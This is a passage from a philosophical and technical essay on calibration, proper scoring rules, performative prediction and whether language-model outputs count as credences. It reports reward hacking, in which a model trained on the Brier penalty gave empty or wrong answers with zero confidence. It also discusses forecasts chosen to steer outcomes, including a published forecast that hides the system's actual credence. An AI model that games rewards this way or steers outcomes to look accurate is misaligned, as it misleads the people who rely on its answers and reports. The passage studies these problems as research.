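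The output of 0.86 is also perfectly calibrated, since the token follows 86% of the times the network gives it that probability. So a calibration test over both contexts wouldn't detect the error in the rare context.

### Calibration before and after post-training

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain how a base model, which is a language model that has only been pretrained, can be calibrated about whole answers when training scores it on single tokens. Part of the explanation is that the log penalties for the tokens in an answer sum to the log penalty for the whole answer. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the penalties are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11. Their sum, 2.41, is the penalty for giving the whole answer its probability of 0.09.

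Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we score only whether the top answer is right, lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the average log penalty from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds these improvements when they are easy for the network to learn. They have only partial proofs of this assumption, so their explanation depends heavily on their experiments.

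Researchers sampled 50 answers to each question from a model and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked how often that group's answer was correct. They ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest.

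Base models were poorly calibrated and underconfident on mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning first. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up a fairly small share of the 50 answers. This fits the theory, which predicts calibration only when a network can easily predict the distribution of its own answers before writing the first token. On a hard problem, the final answer depends on reasoning that the model hasn't yet produced.

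Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model with 7 billion weights. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further on example responses, still with the log score. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation, was much less well calibrated. This method trains a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs and doesn't use a proper score.

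Rewards for correct answers create a similar problem, because they work like the linear penalty. Suppose a certain kind of question has two possible answers, the first is right 70% of the time, and the model gives it with probability *q*. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 1 minus the expected linear penalty, so it is highest when *q* is 1. Training that maximises this reward therefore favours always giving the first answer. The model will be right more often, but its answer probabilities will no longer show how often each answer is right.

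OpenAI reported that post-training harmed GPT-4's calibration, and recent papers describe the same pattern. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and training on human feedback worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to correct the post-trained model's confidence by using the base model as a reference. Their method doesn't require a set of questions with known answers.

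It is less clear how much of the damage comes from the training itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in a chat format, so the format might be partly responsible. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The truth of an answer doesn't depend on who gave it, so the difference in confidence can't reflect the answer's chance of being right.

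### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Pretraining text stays the same whatever a network outputs, but a forecast that people act on can influence the outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default. The higher interest makes default more likely.

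A forecast can be best in two ways. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the expected penalty for forecast *y* when the outcomes result from announcing forecast *x*.

- *x* is performatively stable if *L*(*x*, *x*) ≤ *L*(*x*, *y*) for every forecast *y*.
- *x* is performatively optimal if *L*(*x*, *x*) ≤ *L*(*y*, *y*) for every forecast *y*.

A stable forecast has the lowest penalty of any forecast when we score them all on the outcomes that the stable forecast brings about. An optimal forecast has the lowest penalty when we score each forecast on the outcomes that it would bring about itself. If forecasts don't influence outcomes, the two definitions pick out the same forecasts.

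Suppose that a forecast of *x* makes the chance of some event 0.2 + 0.5*x*. On a strictly proper measure, a stable forecast has to equal the resulting chance, so *x* = 0.2 + 0.5*x*, and the stable forecast is 0.4. But the expected Brier penalty is 0.2 + 0.1*x*, so the optimal forecast is 0.

| Forecast | Resulting chance | Expected Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
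| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

A forecast of 0 is wrong about the chance, but it makes the event rarer and therefore easier to predict. The log score rules out 0 but still favours a forecast that is too low. The expected log penalty is lowest for a forecast of about 0.18, at which the actual chance is 0.29. Alice's credence of 0.625 in her promotion had the same defect.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score solves the problem in every case. For each such score, there are cases in which the only stable forecast, meaning the only one that matches the chances that result from it, is not optimal. These cases aren't rare. If we choose the relation between forecasts and chances at random, under fairly mild assumptions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both stable and optimal.

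With two possible outcomes, a suitable proper score can bring the optimal forecast as close as we like to the resulting chance, if we know a limit on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. But any such score has to penalize errors around some probabilities enormously more than the same errors around others, so it would be hard to use in practice. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee arbitrarily close forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes and the Brier score, and found that the optimal forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities.

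### Which forecast does training find?

The effect depends on how the training procedure computes its adjustments. Ordinary gradient training holds the outcome fixed and computes how the penalty would change with the forecast. In the example, the average slope of the Brier penalty is then 2(*x* − *c*), where *c* is the chance that resulted from the forecast *x*. This slope is zero at 0.4, so training settles on the stable forecast. Other procedures, such as policy gradients, try different forecasts and reinforce those that score well. They follow the slope of the average penalty, 0.2 + 0.1*x*, which always increases with *x*, so they push the forecast down to 0.

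The first procedure resembles the test that Konek and Levinstein apply to credal states, because it holds the facts fixed while it compares forecasts. The second resembles the causal formula. Developers can therefore get different forecasts from the same inaccuracy measure, depending on which procedure they use.

Retraining can even make a model less accurate. Suppose a model first forecasts 0 and its developers keep replacing the forecast with the chance they observe. The forecasts will be 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4. Each new forecast is the best one for the latest data, but the expected penalty rises from 0.20 toward 0.24. Emily's revisions made her less accurate in the same way.

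There can also be several stable forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run, where readers' reactions would make a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 accurate. With their formula, retraining from a forecast of 0.5 lowers it to 0.1, and retraining from 0.7 raises it to 0.9. The starting forecast therefore determines whether the bank is likely to survive, although nobody chose it for that reason.

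Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the influence of forecasts is limited and the loss satisfies certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that without such limits, a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. Stability still has an appeal, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), because the data that result from a stable forecast can't show that another forecast would have been better.

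Oesterheld and colleagues warn that real training may not converge. Developers could also favour optimal forecasts without meaning to. If they compare several training procedures and keep the one with the best total score, they will tend to select procedures that exploit the influence of forecasts, even if each training step ignores it.

### Confidence in an answer the model has chosen

A language model can also influence what it is scored on. Developers often have a model answer a question and then state its confidence that the answer is correct, and whether the answer is correct depends partly on which answer the model gives.

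Suppose the model's best available answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer with confidence 0.6, its expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it instead gives an answer that is sure to be wrong, with confidence 0, its penalty is 0. As in Bob's case, the expected penalty for a confidence that matches the chance *p* of being right is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 whether the answer is certain to be wrong or certain to be right.

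In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several passages, and trained it further with the Brier penalty as the only reward signal. The model then gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. All of its answers were wrong, so its Brier penalty was 0.

### Adding a reward for correctness

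Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding 1 point for a correct answer. If the stated confidence is *q*, the total reward is

1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one.

The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so for any answer the best confidence is still the true chance *p* of being right. With that confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which is *p*². This increases with *p*, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its chance accurately. The 60% answer now earns 0.36 on average, and the answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0.

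The reward is twice the gain from the tickets in Gibbard's argument. That gain also differed from the reversed Brier penalty by a constant when X was true, but the constant didn't matter there because the person couldn't affect whether X was true. Here the model chooses its answer, so the constant rewards it for answering correctly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by a method similar to the ticket argument, averaging over thresholds for how confident a model should be before it answers.

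If the Brier penalty has too much weight, a surely wrong answer can score better than one that might be right. Suppose we double the penalty and keep the reward for correctness at 1 point. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, then has an expected reward of −0.08, while a surely wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. The log score has this problem at any weight, because its penalty for low confidence in a correct answer has no limit. At equal weight, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07.

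*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence reward hacking as a model gaining reward by answering incorrectly with low confidence. It gives a general condition for preventing this. A proper reward creates no incentive for it as long as a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to 0. The Brier penalty alone doesn't meet this condition, since at confidence 0 a correct answer loses 1 point and a wrong one loses nothing. With the extra point for correctness, both earn 0, so the reward meets the condition.

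These proofs show which behaviour has the highest reward, but not whether training will produce it. Damani and colleagues therefore trained a model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. In each response, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. The table compares four versions on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the proportion of correct answers across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence.

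| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and barely reduced accuracy. On the other datasets, the error was still large, though less than half of what it was with the reward for correctness alone. Training on mathematics problems reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues also trained two other models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on HotpotQA. Both improved, but the error on HotpotQA for one of them only fell from 0.36 to 0.23. These figures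 may not carry over to much larger models.

In a simple guessing game with five options, where the model could rarely be confident, rewarding it for correctness and the log score led it to give an invalid answer with confidence 0 nearly every time. The version trained with the Brier score instead guessed correctly 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the log-score version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of deliberately answering wrongly. Tan and colleagues later found that models trained on practical datasets can exploit a badly designed reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence to only some of the questions.

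Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's stated confidences were consistent with one another. They sampled several responses to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Only one of the answers could be correct, so by the probability axioms the total should be at most 1. After training with the combined reward, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets. The reward scores one answer at a time, so it never directly penalizes a model for being 80% confident in each of two answers that can't both be right.

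## Which reading could apply to a trained network's outputs?

A model that outputs 80% confidence in each of two incompatible answers has violated Probabilism only if those numbers are its credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean it literally. The researchers want honest models, and a model could output well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated person, so they need to know how confident the model itself is. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that language models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive and doubt the usual ways of measuring credences.

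### Three candidates

A language model's credences could be the probabilities it assigns to next tokens, the confidence it states in words, or internal states that researchers read with a separate program called a probe. These three can differ for the same proposition.

Pretraining scores next-token probabilities against the training text, not against whether the text is true. Suppose that after some opening words about the capital of Australia, 80% of the training texts continue with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney".

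| Probability of "Canberra" | Average log penalty against the text | Log penalty against the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

If a network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99, training will pull it back toward 0.80, shifting probability to a common mistake. An output of 0.80 would be an excellent credence about which word comes next, but a rather poor one about which city is Australia's capital.

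*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) derives credences in propositions from a model's token probabilities. The method is to imagine asking the model whether a proposition is true, add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, and divide by the total probability of replies that assent or dissent. If assenting replies have a total probability of 0.42 and dissenting ones 0.18, the model's credence is 0.42/0.60 = 0.7. The other 0.40 goes to replies that do neither, such as a refusal to answer.

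Keeling and Street reject formulas of this kind because "probably" and "perhaps" also express opinions. Suppose a model gives 0.03 to "yes", 0.01 to "no" and 0.90 to "probably". The formula gives a credence of 0.75 but leaves out the 0.90 on "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged replies so that they can ask whether a model's hedges match its confidence, which they couldn't do if the hedges helped to define it. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion can leave the credence depending on a tiny share of the probability. Keeling and Street add that rewording a question can change the probabilities even when its meaning stays the same.

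The numbers also depend on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The system divides the raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only replies and "yes" has probability 0.7 at temperature 1, its probability is 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.60 at temperature 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is usually 1.

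Stated confidence has different problems. A model that writes "75%" has sampled those tokens from a probability distribution, and it might write "90%" on another try. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly reveal a credence. They are more open to using the spread of many replies, but say that nobody has explained why the spread should match the model's credence.

Training doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers can't see the beliefs of a model they don't know how to interpret, so they can reward it for true answers but not directly for honest ones. A model that learns to answer truthfully in training may still be dishonest elsewhere. The reward that combines correctness with the Brier score has the same limitation, because it doesn't depend on anything inside the model.

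A probe is meant to detect whether a network treats a sentence as true, using the network's activations while it processes the sentence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe a probing method that was over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had apparently found a feature that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Keeling and Street add that even a successful probe might not be detecting beliefs. If a network had desires whose strength happened to match the truth, a probe could use those instead.

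### Accuracy without anyone being confident

On the evaluative reading, we can judge the accuracy of any of these candidates, but also that of a printed table. Suppose an almanac gives a 30% chance of rain for each of the next ten days, and it rains on three of them. Its total Brier penalty is 3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09 = 2.10. A rival almanac that gives 50% every day gets 2.50, so the first is more accurate, though neither is confident of anything. We should expect this if, as Carr suggests, the evaluative reading ranks functions as abstract objects. So a good score doesn't show that a network's outputs are credences.

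Obeying the probability axioms isn't good evidence either. A network's final step divides by the total, so its next-token probabilities in a given context add up to 1 even if its weights are random. Credences in Hofweber and colleagues' sense aren't guaranteed to obey the axioms, because a model can be likely to assent to both a claim and its negation. They think this could easily happen in a model trained on texts that contradict one another.

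Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for an internal state to be belief-like, and accuracy is only the first. The second is coherence, which includes giving the same result for different wordings of a claim. The third is uniformity, which means that the same way of reading the state works for every subject, including cities and numbers. The fourth is use, which means that the network relies on the state to produce its outputs, in the way that people rely on beliefs. A good almanac might do well on the first three but would fail the fourth, because it doesn't use its numbers for anything.

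### Whose goal would accuracy be?

The goal reading applies only to something that has accuracy as a goal. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that language models have preferences at all. Researchers can get honest forecasts from people by paying them according to the Brier score, but a language model can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would want any. Training with a Brier penalty changes the network instead of offering it something it wants, so it isn't payment either.

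The case is stronger for language agents, which are programs that choose actions with a language model and record their observations and goals in text files. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents have beliefs and desires on many accounts of what those are. If an agent's file lists accurate forecasting as its goal, accuracy may well be its goal. But someone could change that line to "win the game" without changing the network's weights, so the goal would belong to the agent as it was set up, not to the network's outputs in general.

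A network's designers may want its outputs to be accurate, but that isn't enough to make those outputs credences. A weather service also wants its thermometers to be accurate, and their readings aren't credences.

Training may give a network's states a function, as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. Philosophers disagree about where such functions come from. Ruth Millikan traces them to past successes that help explain why a thing exists, while Hofweber and colleagues also appeal to the purpose for which designers choose the training data. Both accounts distinguish what a state is supposed to do from what it happens to do.

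Pretraining keeps whatever improves the prediction of text, so predicting text seems to be what the resulting states are supposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a network might build a largely true model of the world to predict text. But if a simpler, false model predicted the text better, the network's states would still be doing what they are supposed to do. So in the Australia example, a state that keeps "Sydney" at 20% isn't defective.

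Herrmann and Levinstein warn against concluding too quickly that a network trained to predict text doesn't track the truth. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people often track the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. Similarly, a network might track the truth because that helps it predict text. The two papers can agree about these facts. But Hofweber and colleagues think that a belief must have truth as its standard of correctness, while Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether the network represents the truth and uses that representation.

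Hofweber and colleagues think that fine-tuning can supply the missing standard. When people rate a model's answers for truthfulness, training keeps the states that contribute to truthful answers, so these states may come to have truth as part of their function. But they acknowledge that raters reward what they *believe* to be true. If the raters are wrong about 5% of the questions, a state that tracks their opinions will be rewarded every time, while a state that tracks the truth will miss the reward on that 5%. If a state's function depends on what was rewarded, tracking the raters' opinions is at least as good a candidate for that function as tracking the truth.

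In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic about training on human feedback. They argue that it can give a model's internal states the causal and historical connections to the world that meaning requires. This would help settle whether the states are about the world at all, but not whether any of them are beliefs rather than, say, suppositions.

### Tang's problem about degrees

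Even if training did give some internal state the function of representing the world truly, it would still be unclear what makes that state a credence of 0.7 rather than 0.8. Tang raises this problem in *Intentionality and Partial Belief* for two theories of how beliefs get their content. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, a belief is about rain if, in ideal conditions, a person has it only when, and because, it is raining. On Millikan's theory, a belief's content depends on the systems that use it. For example, a frog's visual state represents a fly because the presence of a fly explains how snapping in response to such states has fed frogs.

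Both theories link a belief with the condition in which it is true. If we apply them to credences, they link credences of 0.7 and 0.8 that there is food to the right with the same condition, there being food to the right, so they can't distinguish the two credences.

They can also pick the wrong condition. Suppose the food is either on the left or on the right, and an animal expects food on the left to be three times as nourishing as food on the right. (The numbers are added to Tang's example.) If its credence that the food is on the right is 0.7, it values going right at 0.7 and going left at 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so it goes left and gets fed only if the food is *not* on the right. If its credence is 0.8, the values are 0.8 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so it goes right.

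Linking each credence to an objective chance instead of a truth is a natural repair, but a sensible credence needn't match the chance. Tang gives the example of a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed. A credence of 0.5 in heads is sensible, even though the chance of heads is 0 or 1. Matching the chance isn't what makes an animal successful either. If the food is on the right, an animal that goes right with credence 0.7 will find it even if the chance was 0.75, while an animal whose credence matches the chance exactly can still go left and miss it.

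Tang considers two more repairs. One links a credence to how strongly the person's total evidence supports the proposition. But any body of evidence supports itself to degree 1, and a sensible person isn't quite certain of all her evidence. The other uses calibration and counts a state as a credence of 0.7 in whatever is true in 70% of the normal cases in which the creature is in that state. But a two-headed coin lands heads in every case in which someone has credence 0.5 in heads.

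Training can explain why a network has outputs of different strengths, which may give networks an advantage over frogs, though this is an inference and not part of Tang's argument. A frog only succeeds or fails at getting the fly, whereas training on the log score always treats outputs of 0.7 and 0.8 differently. The penalties are 0.36 and 0.22 if the token follows, and 1.20 and 1.61 if it doesn't.

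But it explains this only for what it scores directly, which in pretraining is the probability of a token. To explain a credence about Australia in the same way, something in training would have to score a number against the facts about Australia. The reward with a Brier term comes closer, because it scores the model's stated confidence against whether its answer is correct. An account based on functions therefore fits stated confidence after such training better than it fits next-token probabilities. The coin example remains a problem, as does any mistake in the answer key.

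### Credences as explanations of choices

Tang doesn't claim that every theory has this difficulty. On David Lewis's theory, for example, a person's credences and desires are whichever ones together make the best sense of her choices. This theory accounts for degrees of credence from the start, because someone with credence 0.7 will accept some bets that someone with credence 0.6 will refuse.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether a single number can explain a language model's answers to many questions about the same case. They used three kinds of cases, with 500 of each: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a game of deduction, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict.

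Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case. Some called for a probability and others for a decision. Several put the same decision in different terms. For instance, a model might have to act if the probability was above one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or consider a bet at 2 to 1. Someone who maximizes expected value should make the same decision in each version.

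They then supposed that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. The probability of a yes decision depends on it through

log-odds of yes = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*,

where *a* and *b* are fixed for each question. They estimated *z* from a model's answers about probabilities and used it to predict the model's decisions, and also did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

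Smolin and Wilder also found that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of *z*, especially for the most capable models. This weakens the doubts Keeling and Street raised two years earlier about reported confidence. The agreement is partly built in, because Smolin and Wilder use the stated probabilities to set the scale of *z*. Stronger evidence comes from their predictions for kinds of decision, and for whole areas, that they left out when fitting their formula. For the most capable models, these predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation.

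These results support the idea that something in capable models guides choices as a credence would. They don't show that this credence-like state is accurate, since a model could choose just as consistently using badly mistaken numbers. It is also unclear whether *z* would be the credence of the network or of a single run of the model. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's degrees of belief change substantially while it reasons, so it may sometimes make more sense to attribute them to a single run.

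### Can a low penalty put the norm in force?

A network's outputs may score very well for accuracy, but this doesn't show that they are credences, since the almanac also scored well. A good score counts as meeting a norm only if the norm already applies. On the constitutive-norm reading, the norm of accuracy applies to a state because it is a credence, so using the low penalty to show that the outputs are credences would be circular.

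The norm also applies to bad credences. Someone who is 99% confident that the moon landings were fake gets a very high penalty, but she certainly has a credence, so a low penalty isn't necessary for having one. Something else must make her state a credence, and we should look for that in networks. Also, a network's penalty falls gradually during training, and no level looks like the point at which the norm would begin to apply to its outputs.

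Hofweber and colleagues avoid the circle by appealing to what training selects for, not to how well it succeeds. In their view, selection for truthfulness gives certain states a function, the function gives them a standard of correctness, and the standard allows them to be beliefs. However, Hofweber and colleagues assume that the states represent the world. Having the function of being accurate also can't be enough to make a state a credence, since thermometers have that function but don't have credences.

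This leaves out the role that made 0.3 the football fan's real credence, whatever she told people, which was to change with the evidence and guide her bets. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use covers part of that role. They describe an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who asked a model whether statements were true and altered the internal states that seemed to mark truth. If a model's answers get systematically worse after such changes, that is evidence that it was using those states. Herrmann and Levinstein say there are no comprehensive tests of use yet, because nobody understands how a language model works as a whole.

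If a state passed such tests and also changed with the evidence, there would be good independent grounds for calling it a credence. The norm of accuracy could then apply to it without circularity, and a low penalty would show that it was a *good* credence.

Hofweber and colleagues apply Joyce's dominance argument to language models. They conclude that models fine-tuned for truthfulness ought to obey the probability axioms, but that merely pretrained models need not. However, they seem to switch readings partway through the argument. They start from truth as the standard of correctness for belief, which is the constitutive-norm reading, and then reason about what a model should do "if the goal is truth". The standard doesn't yield Probabilism without a further rule, and the goal yields it only for propositions whose truth doesn't depend on the model's credences. Their conclusion may still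 be right for most propositions, but it needs another premise.

They don't extend the argument to conditionalization, because they think it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein are more open to doing so. A model can learn from a prompt, so it may be reasonable to expect some consistency between its earlier and later opinions in the same conversation.

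### Fitting the outcome or steering it

Cases in which forecasts affect outcomes suggest another test of what a system's outputs do. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) points out that a forecaster in such cases can predict well either by learning what the world is like now or by steering it toward outcomes that suit the forecast.

In the earlier example, the event's chance is 0.2 + 0.5*x* when the published forecast is *x*. If the current forecast is 0.4, it matches the chance and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. Measured against the present chance of 0.4, a new forecast of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.40, so it fits worse by 0.16. But publishing 0 lowers the chance to 0.2, which reduces the expected penalty to 0.20. The 0.20 improvement from steering the event is larger than the 0.16 lost through worse fit.

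We could explain a rule like this to a system, check that it understands, and ask for a forecast that we will publish. The distinction between learning and steering comes from work on forecasts in general. Using it to look for credences is an inference from that work.

| Published forecast | What the system has done | What this would suggest | What it would not show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | Fitted the outcome | The output behaves as a credence should on the evaluative reading | That it is a credence |
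| 0 | Steered the outcome | The output works like an act chosen for its results | That the system has no credences |
| 0.2 | Ignored its own influence | The system hasn't applied the rule | Anything about fitting or steering |

Fitting isn't enough for having credences, because an almanac can do it if its publisher keeps replacing the forecast with the last observed frequency.

A system that steers may have credences it doesn't announce. Suppose it publishes a forecast of 0 and can then buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. If it buys at 15 cents but refuses at 25, it acts as if its credence were about 0.2. The published 0 would then be like a bluff in poker, which also depends on what the player really expects. But steering doesn't always involve expectations, since training with policy gradients can push a forecast to 0 without them.

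On the goal reading, Emily should have whatever credences lead to the most accuracy, so an output that steers does what a credence should do. Someone who accepts this reading can't treat steering as evidence that an output isn't a credence.

The test would need a carefully chosen rule for how the chance depends on the forecast. If the chance equals the forecast, as in Bob's case, every forecast fits. If announcing a forecast moves the chance away from it, there may be no forecast that fits, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. The system should also have no reason to want or avoid the event. A system that announces a low probability of a bank run might be trying to protect the bank rather than to score well.

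The system's training matters as well. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper scores can reward forecasters for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of scores that doesn't. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several forecasters compete. A system trained in either way might fit its forecasts to outcomes only because training never rewarded it for steering outcomes. Researchers would therefore have to know how developers trained the system, and test it in situations unlike those in its training. Pretraining can't serve as a test, because the system's outputs can't affect what they predict.
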